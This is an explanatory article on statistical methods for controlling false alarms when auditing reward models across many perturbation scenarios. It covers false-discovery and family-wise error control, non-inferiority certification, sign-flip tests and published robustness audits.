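# Controlling false alarms when auditing reward models across many stress scenarios

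## What a reward-model stress audit tests, and why many tests produce false alarms

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers use it to train language models, as a stand-in for human judgement, because people cannot grade every response that training produces. A stress audit measures whether the scores hold up under changes to the text that should not matter, such as a typing error or a different layout. Auditors usually check many such changes on many reward models, and each check is a statistical test with its own chance of raising a false alarm.

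### From two scores to a preference confidence

Reward models became common through a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train the reward model on these choices. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to raise the scores. Because the optimiser uses only the scores, if the reward model gives extra points for length or a certain format, training will push the language model towards longer answers or that format, whether or not people like them.

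A single score means little by itself. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{A is better than B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of responses A and B. The probability depends only on the difference between them, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged, as Lambert notes in the reward-model chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When A is the response people judged better, this probability is the reward model's preference confidence.

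Suppose the better response scores 2.0 and the worse one 0.8. The difference is 1.2 and the preference confidence is 0.77. An auditor then adds typing errors to the prompt, and the scores become 1.5 and 1.1. The difference shrinks to 0.4 and the confidence to 0.60. The confidence has fallen by 0.17, but a count of correct rankings would not change because the better response still scores higher.

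### What counts as a perturbation

A perturbation is a change to a prompt or response that should not alter which response is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for two animal species living in the ocean. The better response is "Dolphin and shark." The worse one lists sharks, whales and dolphins, one more than the prompt asked for. A perturbed version adds typos from neighbouring keys, so "ocean" becomes "pcean" and "sharks" becomes "syarks". A human reader would still pick the first response.

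The requirement is that the order of the two responses stays the same, though their scores may change somewhat. Quotation marks around a response might justify a slightly lower score for style, but if both responses have them, the order should not change. Some perturbations are more certain to meet this requirement than others. A fixed template that adds quotation marks cannot change the meaning, but a paraphrase by a language model can. Wu and colleagues checked such cases manually on a small scale, and for three of their automatic rewrites they also set a minimum similarity to the original text. If a paraphrase really does make the worse response the better one, a fall in confidence is correct, but the audit would record it as a defect. No statistical correction could fix that error.

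Auditors also sort prompts into families, such as chat, code and safety. A cell is one combination of reward model, prompt family and perturbation, tested once.

### The vocabulary of one test and of many

Suppose typing errors lower the preference confidence on nine of the ten prompts in a cell. The null hypothesis is that the perturbation has no real effect in this cell. In a simple version, a fall and a rise are equally likely on each prompt, as with a fair coin. The probability of nine or more falls out of ten is then 11 in 1,024, or 0.011. That number is the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

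The significance level is a threshold the auditor sets beforehand, usually 0.05. If the p-value is at or below it, the auditor declares the cell vulnerable. Nine falls out of ten meet this threshold, and eight (p = 0.055) just miss it. At a level of 0.05, a cell with no real effect will produce a false alarm up to one time in twenty.

The opposite mistake is to miss a real weakness. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Suppose typing errors truly lower the confidence on 80% of all prompts of this kind. With ten prompts, the auditor needs at least nine falls to reach the 0.05 level. That happens only 38% of the time, so the test usually misses the weakness. With 40 prompts, the auditor needs 26 falls, and power rises to 99%. A stricter threshold lowers power. At the 0.01 level, confidence must fall on all ten prompts in the smaller sample, and power drops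 from 38% to 11%. Every method that guards against false alarms by tightening the threshold reduces power in this way.

An audit with many cells needs error rates for the whole test family, that is, the set of tests over which the auditor controls an error rate together. Imagine an audit of 20 cells that a team runs four times with fresh prompts, and an observer who somehow knows which cells have no real effect:

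| Repetition | Cells declared vulnerable | False alarms among them | False discovery proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of the vulnerabilities declared in one audit that are false alarms, and it is zero if the auditor declares none. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP over repetitions of the audit. The four rows give a rough FDR estimate of 0.10. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false alarm in the test family. Two of the four repetitions contain a false alarm, which gives a rough FWER estimate of 0.5, so an audit can have a high FWER even when its FDR is modest.

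A real auditor sees only one row of this table, without the column of false alarms. The FDP of a finished audit is therefore unknown, and a correction for the number of tests can control only the FDR or the FWER.

### How wide audits have become

*reWordBench*, from researchers at Meta and MIT, applies 28 transformations to RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Nine are controlled transformations that fill fixed templates, for example by adding a random web link or encoding the prompt in a simple cipher. Ten are naturalistic and imitate everyday noise such as typing errors, paraphrases and faulty speech recognition. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety prompts. The paper tests each transformation on ten reward models, seven that output a score and three that name the better of two responses, which makes 280 comparisons of accuracy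 before and after a transformation.

Some of the drops are too large to be plausibly explained by chance. One transformation adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the faulty one. It cut one model's accuracy from 96% to 10%. In the mathematics prompts, the correct solution always gave its answer in one format and the wrong solution in another. Swapping the formats cut one leading model's accuracy from 95% to 73%. The score-giving model with the highest accuracy on the original prompts no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 transformations.

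Other entries are much harder to interpret. Extra spaces around punctuation lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points in each of the ten models. Adding a random Twitter handle changed accuracy by anywhere from a two-point loss to a nine-point gain. Wu and colleagues report accuracies and drops without p-values or any correction for the number of comparisons, so a reader cannot tell which of the small changes would recur with new prompts.

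*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning instead of the finished response. Its audit framework, first called PRMProbe in an earlier paper with the same title, applies eight kinds of change to mathematical solutions. Four preserve the meaning (rewording, adding words, cutting words, reordering a step) and are perturbations in the sense above. The other four corrupt the solution or its question, for example by changing the numbers in the question but not the solution. A good reward model should lower its score sharply for these four.

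Across the two models in this part of the study, the meaning-preserving changes moved the average reward by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changed numbers lowered it by 0.85 in one model and 0.45 in the other. Tiwari and colleagues report means and standard deviations for these 16 combinations, without significance tests or a correction for multiple testing. Tests alone would not have settled much, because even a small shift can be highly statistically significant. The largest of the small shifts is a fall of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.07, which with only 100 solutions is almost six standard errors from zero.

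*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) does use significance tests. It examines five reward models for biases concerning length, expressions of uncertainty, the position of an answer in a list, agreement with the user, and the writing style of particular language models. The length test measured how often a reward model scored a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one, first when the correct solution was concise and then when it was wordy. With the wordy solutions, one older model's accuracy rose from 50% to 84%, which shows a clear preference for length, while a newer model's accuracy fell from 81% to 56%. Prefixing correct answers with an admission of uncertainty lowered the five models' accuracy by about 23 percentage points on average.

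The detailed results of Fein and colleagues contain about 220 comparisons, most of them between a reward model before and after a repair they propose. They mark a comparison as significant when p is below 0.05 or when a 95% interval excludes zero, and they mention no correction for the number of tests. If none of the 220 effects were real, about 11 would still be marked significant. Many of the differences are so large that a correction would hardly affect them, such as a rise in one rate from 1.8% to 52.1%. For others, such as a position gap that shrank from 19.1 to 18.2 points, whether the result stays significant after correction depends on the exact p-value. Most of the tables show only whether p fell below 0.05, so readers cannot apply a correction themselves.

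Even a striking percentage can be based on few prompts. *HARVE* (2026), which introduces a method for making reward models more robust, tests eight models on pairs of a good response and one that exploits a known weakness. In one subcategory, one model gave the good response the higher score in 21.43% of pairs and another did so in 40.00%, both below the 50% expected from random scoring. The smallest subcategory that can yield both percentages has 70 pairs. If that is its size, random scoring would get 40% or less about 6% of the time, so the second result would not be significant at the 0.05 level even if it were the only test.

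Evaluation papers outside reward modelling show how correction can change results. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) applies Holm's method, which limits the FWER, to 48 comparisons of language-model behaviour. After correction, 28 remain significant, and the number of test settings with at least one significant result falls from ten to nine out of twelve, but the main finding still holds. In *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for conversational assistants, three of six correlations between its "recovery" score and older benchmarks are significant without correction. All three remain significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the FDR, but none does under Holm's.

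### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose an auditor runs ten independent tests at the 0.05 level and no perturbation has any real effect. Each test has a 0.95 chance of raising no false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm across all ten is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The expected number of false alarms is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Both figures grow quickly as the auditor adds tests.

| Tests, none with a real effect | Expected false alarms at 0.05 | Chance of at least one, if independent |
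|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 260 | 13 | over 99.9% |
| 1,300 | 65 | over 99.9% |

The last two rows correspond to a published audit. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 reward models under ten perturbations, which gives 260 cells for one prompt family and 1,300 for five.

These figures are for the worst case, in which every null hypothesis is true. Only cells without a real effect can produce false alarms, and how much those false alarms matter depends on how many true findings surround them. The same threshold therefore gives a less reliable list of weaknesses when the reward models are more robust. Suppose an audit tests 260 cells at a threshold of 0.05 with 80% power. If 160 cells have a real weakness, the auditor can expect 128 true detections and 5 false alarms, so about 4% of the declared vulnerabilities are wrong. If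 only 20 cells have one, the auditor can expect 16 true detections and 12 false alarms, so about 43% are wrong.

The 40% figure assumes that the ten tests are independent, because their probabilities can be multiplied only if the result of one test carries no information about the others. Cells in an audit are rarely independent. The same prompts recur under every perturbation, several reward models may share a base model or a training pipeline, and a random username is a similar perturbation to a random web link. If the ten tests were exact copies of one another, they would all raise a false alarm together or not at all, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be only 5%. If no two tests could raise a false alarm at once, the chance would be ten times 0.05, or 50%, so independence is not the worst case.

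The expected count is one half in all three situations. The ten copies have a 5% chance of producing ten false alarms and a 95% chance of producing none, which averages to 0.5. The number of false alarms is a sum in which each test contributes one or zero, and the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, however strongly the parts depend on one another. So a grid of 260 tests has 13 expected false alarms under any pattern of dependence, provided each test by itself has a false-alarm rate of exactly 0.05.

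Dependence between tests changes how false alarms are distributed across audits. With 260 independent tests, an audit would usually produce between 6 and 20 false alarms. With strongly dependent tests, most audits would produce few, but an occasional one would produce a great many, often grouped in the same row or column of the grid. For example, *reWordBench* shows small drops in accuracy in ten models for spaces around punctuation. All ten scored the same prompts, so an unlucky selection of prompts could have lowered their accuracy together, and their agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent results would be.

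## Deciding what the audit claims and which error to limit

An auditor should first decide what the audit will claim, because the claim determines the test family and the error rate to control. If the audit lists weaknesses, some of them may be false alarms. If it claims that a model is robust, the danger is that the auditor has missed a weakness, and a stricter threshold for declaring weaknesses makes that more likely.

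### Four claims and their test families

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Test family | Error to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This model fails under this perturbation" | The perturbation does not lower confidence in this cell | One cell, chosen in advance | False-alarm rate of the single test |
| "This model fails somewhere" | No perturbation lowers this model's confidence | All cells of the model | FWER |
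| "Here is a list of weaknesses to repair" | One null hypothesis per cell | Every cell that could have entered the list | FDR, or FWER if a single wrong entry is expensive |
| "This model withstands every scenario" | At least one scenario lowers confidence by an intolerable amount | All scenarios the claim covers | Probability of a false certificate |

The first claim needs no correction, provided the auditor chose the cell before seeing the results. *Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) illustrates this with a trial that compared a cancer drug with a placebo on ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value was 0.007, for an index of how well patients function in daily life. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.07, so nothing in the trial was significant. If the researchers had declared beforehand that this index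 was their main interest, the 0.007 would have needed no correction. Likewise, a p-value of 0.007 for a reward model under typing errors needs no correction if the auditor set out to test typing errors, but it does if the auditor picked them because they turned out to be the worst of ten perturbations.

The boundaries of a test family are partly a matter of choice, and Pawitan and Sjölander doubt that any formal rule can set them. If the family were "all tests in one paper", researchers could avoid correction by splitting their results into several papers. A workable rule for audits is to include every cell that could have produced the claim given to the reader. Take a grid of 26 models and ten perturbations. If each developer sees only the results for its own model, a family of ten cells per model is reasonable, and Bonferroni sets the threshold at 0.005. But if all 26 models are robust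 and the results are independent, a 5% FWER for each model means the chance of wrongly accusing at least one can reach 1 − 0.95^26, or 74%. If the auditor publishes the whole grid and names the models that failed, the family is all 260 cells, and the Bonferroni threshold drops to 0.00019.

### Failing somewhere, and failing in several places

To claim that a model fails somewhere, the auditor needs a significant result in only one cell. Statisticians call this a union-intersection test. Its null hypothesis is that every perturbation is harmless, which is the intersection of the individual null hypotheses. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so this claim does need a correction for multiple testing.

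An audit can support the joint claim that a model has a weakness somewhere even when no single cell is significant. In the chat results of Zang and colleagues, the confidence of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 fell under all ten perturbations, with effect sizes from 0.03 to 0.19, but none of the drops was significant. If harmless perturbations were independent and equally likely to raise or lower average confidence, all ten would lower it in one audit out of 1,024. The ten results share their prompts, so they are not independent, and the real probability is higher, perhaps much higher. Still, the pattern is some evidence that the model has a weakness.

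"Somewhere" is a weak statement, and a developer will want to know how widespread the problem is. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, faced this question when comparing two algorithms on many datasets. They used a partial conjunction test, developed by Benjamini and Heller, in which the null hypothesis is that fewer than *u* of the *N* effects are real. In the version that allows any dependence between the tests, the p-value is

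$$p^{u/N} = (N - u + 1)\, p_{(u)}$$

where $p_{(u)}$ is the *u*-th smallest of the *N* p-values. The auditor starts at *u* = 1 and moves up until the result exceeds 0.05.

Suppose the five smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.003, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03. The formula gives 0.010, 0.027, 0.032 and 0.084 for *u* = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Only the first three are below 0.05, so the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that the model fails under at least three perturbations. Counting the p-values below 0.05 would give five, but without that guarantee.

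At *u* = 1, the formula is the Bonferroni test of "fails somewhere". At *u* = *N*, the multiplier is one, so the auditor compares the largest p-value with 0.05 without correction. To claim that a model withstands every scenario, the auditor applies this same rule to p-values from a different kind of test.

### Showing that a model withstands every scenario

Failing to find a weakness does not show that a reward model is robust, because the test may have had too few prompts to detect one. For example, the Skywork model's largest drop, 0.19, is not marked as significant, although the same table marks a drop of 0.11 in another model as significant.

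Zang and colleagues define a model as suitable under a perturbation if its average preference confidence falls by no more than a tolerable margin *m*. But the null hypothesis in their test is that confidence does not fall at all, and they judge a model unsuitable when the p-value is below the significance level and the effect size exceeds *m*. This rule can establish that a model is unsuitable, but when it does not, the model may be suitable or there may be too little evidence to tell.

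To establish suitability, the auditor has to reverse the hypotheses and try to reject, for each scenario, the null hypothesis that the true average fall is at least *m*. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test, because they use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin. The auditor computes a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound for the average fall and rejects the null hypothesis if the bound is below *m*.

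Suppose the margin is a fall of 0.05 in preference confidence, the audit uses 400 prompts, and the falls have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error is 0.20/√400 = 0.01, and the upper bound lies about 0.016 above the observed average. A model with an average fall of 0.02 passes because its bound is 0.036. A model with an average fall of 0.04 does not pass because its bound is 0.056, even though 0.04 is below the margin.

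For the full claim, the null hypothesis is that at least one scenario lowers confidence by *m* or more. The auditor certifies the model only if every non-inferiority test rejects. Roger Berger described this type of procedure in 1982 as an intersection-union test, because the null hypothesis is the union of the individual null hypotheses and its rejection region is the intersection of theirs.

Each test can run at the full 0.05 level. To see why, suppose the claim is false because translation lowers confidence by more than the margin. A false certificate requires all ten tests to reject, and the translation test is one of them. So

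$$P(\text{all ten tests reject}) \le P(\text{the translation test rejects}) \le 0.05.$$

The auditor does not need to know which scenario is the harmful one, and the tests may depend on one another in any way.

The price is power, because a robust model has to pass every test. In the example above, a model with a true fall of 0.02 passes a single test 91% of the time. If it has the same true fall in every scenario and the tests are independent, its chance of a certificate shrinks quickly:

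| Scenarios in the claim | Chance of certifying the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 16% |

Scenarios that share prompts tend to pass or fail together, so the loss is usually smaller than it would be if their results were independent. With ten independent scenarios, the auditor would need about 600 prompts per scenario instead of 400 to certify this model 80% of the time.

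The result also depends heavily on the margin, for which Zang and colleagues offer no default value. In one experiment they set it to the largest effect size that had not reached significance among ten selected models. Smaller audits leave larger effects non-significant, so this method gives them a more lenient margin. It would be better to base the margin on the consequences of a fall. In the same experiment, Zang and colleagues trained language models with each of the ten reward models, and the reward models with greater measured weaknesses generally produced language models that did worse under perturbation (rank correlation −0.88). They had picked five strong and five weak reward models, which probably inflates the correlation, but an auditor could use data of this kind to find how large a fall must be to matter.

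### How drug regulators separate the cases

Drug trials raise the same questions, and regulators have had to answer them in writing. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) is non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration for companies that measure several outcomes, or endpoints, in one trial. It divides endpoints into three families:

- Primary endpoints establish that the drug works and form the basis for approval.
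- Secondary endpoints can support further claims about the drug. Companies test them formally only after success on the primary endpoints, and the error control has to cover both families together.
- Exploratory endpoints serve research and the search for new hypotheses. They need no correction, because companies generally do not use them to support conclusions.

Whether primary endpoints need correction depends on what counts as success. A burn treatment might succeed by either closing wounds faster or reducing scarring. That gives the company two chances to succeed, so the FDA requires control of the overall error rate. A migraine drug may have to improve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The FDA calls these co-primary endpoints and sees no multiplicity problem, since there is only one way to succeed.

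The FDA also calculates that two independent endpoints with 80% power each give only a 64% chance of succeeding on both, so it recommends a larger trial with about 90% power for each endpoint. Some have suggested compensating for the lost power by testing each endpoint at a level of 0.06 or 0.07, but the FDA does not accept this. The intersection-union argument supports that refusal. If a drug fails on one endpoint and easily succeeds on the other, the probability of a false success is close to the level used for the endpoint on which it fails.

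Generic drug approval works similarly. A company has to show that the ratio of the two products' average measurements lies between 80% and 125%. It tests the hypothesis that the ratio is too low and the hypothesis that it is too high, and must reject both at the full significance level.

The FDA describes another option, the composite endpoint, which combines several outcomes into one variable and so needs only one test. An auditor could similarly test the average fall across all ten perturbations. But the FDA warns that a composite can look favourable while an important component gets worse, and an average over perturbations could likewise hide a large fall under translation.

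An auditor can adopt most of this scheme. The primary scenarios are those in which a failure would block a model's release, and the auditor specifies them and their analysis before scoring any prompts. The rest are exploratory, and the auditor can report their results without correcting for multiple comparisons as long as the report does not present them as established weaknesses. In a comment to the FDA, the economists Niehaus, Viviano and Wuthrich asked for more clarity and consistency, but they also started from the regulatory decision and controlled the rate of mistaken approvals.

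### The case against correcting

Some researchers think correcting for multiple comparisons is usually a mistake. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, the epidemiologist Rothman (1990) argued that correction makes sense only under a "universal null hypothesis", in which chance is the first explanation for everything in the data. He held that science starts from the opposite premise, that nature follows regular laws. Correction reduces false alarms where there is no real effect, but it also causes researchers to miss more real effects. Rothman thought scientists should not be so afraid of following a wrong lead that they overlook an important one.

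Part of this argument is mistaken because, as Frane replied, Bonferroni's method controls the FWER even when only some of the null hypotheses are true. If 100 of 260 cells have no real effect, the chance of any false alarm is at most 100 × 0.05/260, or about 2%. Rothman's point about missed effects is harder to dismiss, and its importance depends on how common real effects are and how serious it is to miss one.

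*Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024) argues that it is illogical to correct a threshold for multiple tests and then interpret each result separately. A test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting its own null hypothesis, however many other tests the researcher runs. The risk of error grows with the number of tests only for the joint claim that at least one effect exists. In Rubin's view, the correction limits errors in that joint claim, which researchers who interpret each result separately never make. In one example, a study of learning strategies found p-values of 0.003 and 0.048. The researchers corrected the threshold to 0.025 and dismissed the second result, although each result answered its own question. Rubin also cites a review of 109 psychology articles that used corrections, in all of which the researchers interpreted every test individually.

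Rubin's argument holds for a claim about one cell that the auditor chose in advance, but not for a list of weaknesses, because readers of the list look only at the cells that the auditor declared vulnerable. Benjamini (2020), in *Selective Inference*, blames this kind of selection for many failures to replicate results. In the earlier example with 20 real weaknesses among 260 cells, each robust cell had only a 5% chance of a false alarm, yet about 43% of the entries on the list were wrong. A developer needs the 43% figure to judge how far to trust the list.

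Rubin also holds that a corrected union-intersection test supports only the joint claim and cannot identify which effect is real. Perneger complained in 1998 that this leaves researchers like a doctor who orders 20 laboratory tests and learns only that some are abnormal. Frane answers that this objection describes a single overall test. Bonferroni and similar methods limit the chance of making any false statement about an individual hypothesis, so the auditor may identify which cells show an effect.

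In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) object to the null hypothesis because they rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero. They therefore worry less about false alarms than about getting the sign of an effect wrong or badly misjudging its size. Instead of correcting for multiple comparisons, they recommend a multilevel model, which treats the effects as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the overall average, with noisier estimates pulled more strongly.

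Suppose one perturbation shows an average fall of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.04. Across all perturbations the average fall is 0.01, and the true effects vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.02. The model gives this result a weight of 0.02²/(0.02² + 0.04²) = 0.2, so the new estimate is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.028. The 95% interval shifts from [0.02, 0.18] to [−0.01, 0.06], which includes zero. A correction would have left the estimate at 0.10 and only widened the interval.

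Gelman and colleagues apply a multilevel model to a programme for premature and low-birth-weight infants at eight sites. Without correction, seven sites show a significant effect. Bonferroni leaves five, and a method that controls the FDR leaves six. The multilevel model moves the eight estimates closer together, which they justify by reasoning that all the sites measured the same phenomenon.

That reasoning fits less well when perturbations have very different effects. Zang and colleagues report an effect size for one reward model of 0.74 under translation and −0.07 under added emphasis marks. A statistical model that pulled both towards one average would understate the damage from translation. The auditor can give different groups of perturbations their own averages, but the conclusions then depend on how well those groups fit, and the method does not guarantee a particular error rate over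 repeated audits. The auditor can answer the objection about exact zeros more easily, by testing whether the fall exceeds a small margin instead of zero.

### Weighing a missed failure against a false alarm

Much of the disagreement is about how much harm each kind of error does, which Pawitan and Sjölander describe as highly specific to the context. Suppose again that 20 of 260 cells have a real weakness and that each test has 80% power at the 0.05 level. The table below gives the approximate expected number of errors under three policies, and the total harm for three pairs of weights on the two kinds of error. The FDR policy uses the Benjamini-Hochberg method at 5%, and the FWER policy uses Bonferroni at 5%.

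| Policy | False alarms | Missed failures | Cost if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1 | Cost if both cost 1 | Cost if a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12 | 4 | 52 | 16 | 1,204 |
| FDR | 0.3 | 14 | 142 | 15 | 42 |
| FWER | 0.05 | 17 | 171 | 17 | 22 |

Making no correction is best when a missed failure does much more harm than a false alarm, as for a team that can check a suspected weakness in an hour but would lose weeks of training to a flawed reward model. FWER control is best when even one false alarm would do great damage, for example if the audit decides whether a company may sell its model. When the two errors are equally harmful, the three policies perform about the same, with FDR control slightly ahead.

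If weaknesses are common, the case for a lenient policy is stronger. With 160 real weaknesses, and false alarms and misses weighted equally, the loss is 37 without correction, 54 with FDR control and 137 with FWER control. FDR control has the lowest loss of the three once a false alarm is weighted about ten times as heavily as a miss, and FWER control does at a hundred times. These figures depend on the assumed power. With many more prompts per cell, all three policies would miss few weaknesses and the choice would matter less.

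The people who run an audit and those who read it may also weigh false alarms and missed problems differently. Pawitan and Sjölander observe that scientists may worry more about missing a discovery, while the public dislikes being misled and has less patience for provisional results. A threshold that suits an internal repair list may therefore be too lenient for a public ranking of models.

### Screening first and confirming later

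An auditor can often avoid the trade-off by working in two stages. The first is an uncorrected screen at the 0.05 level, which in the example flags about 28 cells, of which 16 are real weaknesses and 12 are false alarms. In the second, the auditor treats the flagged cells as leads and retests only those, on fresh prompts and with a correction.

The second-stage correction needs to cover only the 28 flagged cells, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/28, or 0.0018, instead of 0.00019. This is valid because the fresh prompts played no part in the selection. A robust cell flagged because of an unlucky set of prompts has no more than the usual chance of a low p-value in the second test. If the auditor reused the original prompts, they would produce the same misleading results, and all 12 false alarms might remain.

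Because so few cells remain, the auditor can also use more prompts for each. If the second stage uses four times as many prompts per cell, it confirms nearly all of the 16 real weaknesses, with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. A single Bonferroni-corrected audit of all 260 cells, using the same total number of prompts, would find only about six. However, the four weaknesses that the screen missed remain undiscovered, so a cell that the screen did not flag is not necessarily robust.

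## Computing one valid p-value for each scenario

Every correction for multiple testing takes one p-value per cell and works only if those p-values are valid. In a cell with no real effect, a valid p-value is at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, at or below 0.001 at most 0.1% of the time, and so on for any threshold. Small thresholds matter most in a wide audit, because a correction over 1,300 cells may compare each p-value with 0.00004.

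### The design of Reward Auditor

The worked example is the audit of 26 reward models that Zang and colleagues presented at ICML 2026. Twenty-one of the models output a score directly. Two are language models trained on preference data, and their scores come from the probabilities they assign to a response. The other three are general chat models that read both responses and name the better one, and their scores are the log-probabilities of answering "A" and "B".

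The prompts come from the benchmark *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Most of its response pairs come from a single language model, so the worse response usually contains a subtle error but is otherwise similar in quality. The audit uses five subsets as prompt families: chat, mathematics, code, harmless prompts that sound alarming, and harmful prompts. The better response answers the user in the harmless subset and refuses in the harmful subset.

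Five perturbations change the prompt by adding emphasis marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link or typing errors. The other five rewrite the responses by swapping in synonyms, lengthening the text, adding headings and lists, translating it, or translating and restructuring it at once. The rewrites are riskier because they can introduce errors. In Zang and colleagues' example of lengthening, the original response correctly works out that the 23rd of a month beginning on a Monday is a Tuesday, but the longer version concludes that it is a Wednesday, so a fall in the reward model's confidence would be correct.

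For each prompt, the auditor computes the preference confidence before and after the perturbation and subtracts the second from the first. This gives one fall $d_i$ per prompt, which is negative if confidence rose. With $N$ prompts, a mean fall $\bar d$ and a standard deviation $s_d$, the effect size and the test statistic are

$$\hat e = \frac{\bar d}{s_d}, \qquad t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{N}} = \hat e\,\sqrt{N}.$$

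Working with differences removes the variation between easy and hard prompts. Suppose confidence has a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts both before and after the perturbation, and the two values have a correlation of 0.9. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.11. An audit that used separate prompts for the two conditions would need ten times as many prompts in each condition to estimate the mean fall with the same precision.

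A sign-flip test converts $t$ into a p-value for the decision rule, which also requires an effect size above the margin $m$.

### What the audit found

The published tables mark significant falls with stars, and 354 of the 1,300 cells have one.

| Subset | Prompts | Cells with a significant fall, out of 260 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 107 |
| Mathematics | 529 | 28 |
| Code | 228 | 16 |
| Safety, harmless prompts | 157 | 113 |
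| Safety, harmful prompts | 284 | 90 |

Mathematics has the most prompts and so the best chance of revealing a small fall, so its low count reflects robustness rather than a lack of power. In the chat subset, translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 models. Synonyms did so for 20, a web link for 13, a username for 12, typing errors for 11, extra spaces for three and emphasis marks for two. Zang and colleagues write that 21 models failed under both prompt and response perturbations, but their chat table has stars in both groups for 15.

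Zang and colleagues took the five reward models with the lowest measured risk in the chat subset and the five with the highest. They used each to train two language models from the same starting point, one on clean chat prompts and one on perturbed prompts with the model steered towards the altered response styles. GPT-5 then compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk and the win rate of the model trained under perturbation was −0.881. When they used the change in the reward model's accuracy instead of its risk, the correlation was only −0.261 (p = 0.47).

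This is weaker evidence than it looks. If all five low-risk models beat all five high-risk ones, but risk predicted nothing within either group, the expected correlation would still be −0.76. The result therefore mainly shows that the two extremes differ, and leaves open whether risk can rank the sixteen models in between. The comparison with accuracy is also uneven, because the ten models were selected from the extremes of risk, not the extremes of accuracy change. With ten models, a rough 95% interval for the second correlation runs from −0.77 to 0.44, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible.

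### The sign-flip test, step by step

The test assumes that if a perturbation has no real effect, a fall of 0.05 on a given prompt was as likely as a rise of 0.05. The auditor can therefore reverse the signs of the differences at random to see what results chance alone would produce.

Suppose the falls on six prompts are 0.12, 0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and −0.04, which add up to 0.32. Six signs can be arranged in 64 ways. Three arrangements give a total of 0.32 or more: the observed one, the one with all six values positive, and the one with only the 0.03 negative. The p-value is 3/64, or 0.047.

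With 129 prompts there are about 7 × 10^38 arrangements, so the auditor samples them:

1. Compute the fall for each prompt and the observed $t$.
2. Toss a fair coin for each prompt, and reverse the sign of its fall if the coin shows tails.
3. Compute $t$ again from the new signs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times, and let $c$ be the number of repetitions in which $t$ is at least as large as the observed value.
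5. Report $p = (c+1)/(B+1)$.

The auditor could use the plain mean instead of $t$ and get the same p-value. Reversing the signs of differences doesn't change their squares, so a larger mean always goes with a larger $t$.

The 1s added in the formula count the observed arrangement as one of the $B+1$ possibilities. If the perturbation has no effect, the observed arrangement is equally likely to take any rank among them, so $p$ is at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. The simpler estimate $c/B$ lacks this guarantee. Zang and colleagues, following a proof by Phipson and Smyth (2010), calculate that its false-alarm rate at the 0.05 level is 5.9% with 100 flips.

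The simpler estimate is a bigger problem in a wide audit because it can be exactly zero, and a p-value of zero passes every correction. With 999 flips, a cell with no real effect has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting $c = 0$, so 1,300 such cells will produce 1.3 p-values of zero on average.

### How many flips a corrected audit needs

The smallest p-value the formula can give is $1/(B+1)$. Under Bonferroni's method at the 0.05 level, no cell can therefore be significant unless

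$$\frac{1}{B+1} \le \frac{0.05}{\text{number of tests}}.$$

For 260 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00019 and $B$ must be at least 5,199. For 1,300 tests, it is 0.000038 and $B$ must be at least 25,999. With the common choice of 999 flips, no result in either audit could be significant after Bonferroni correction, however badly the reward models behaved.

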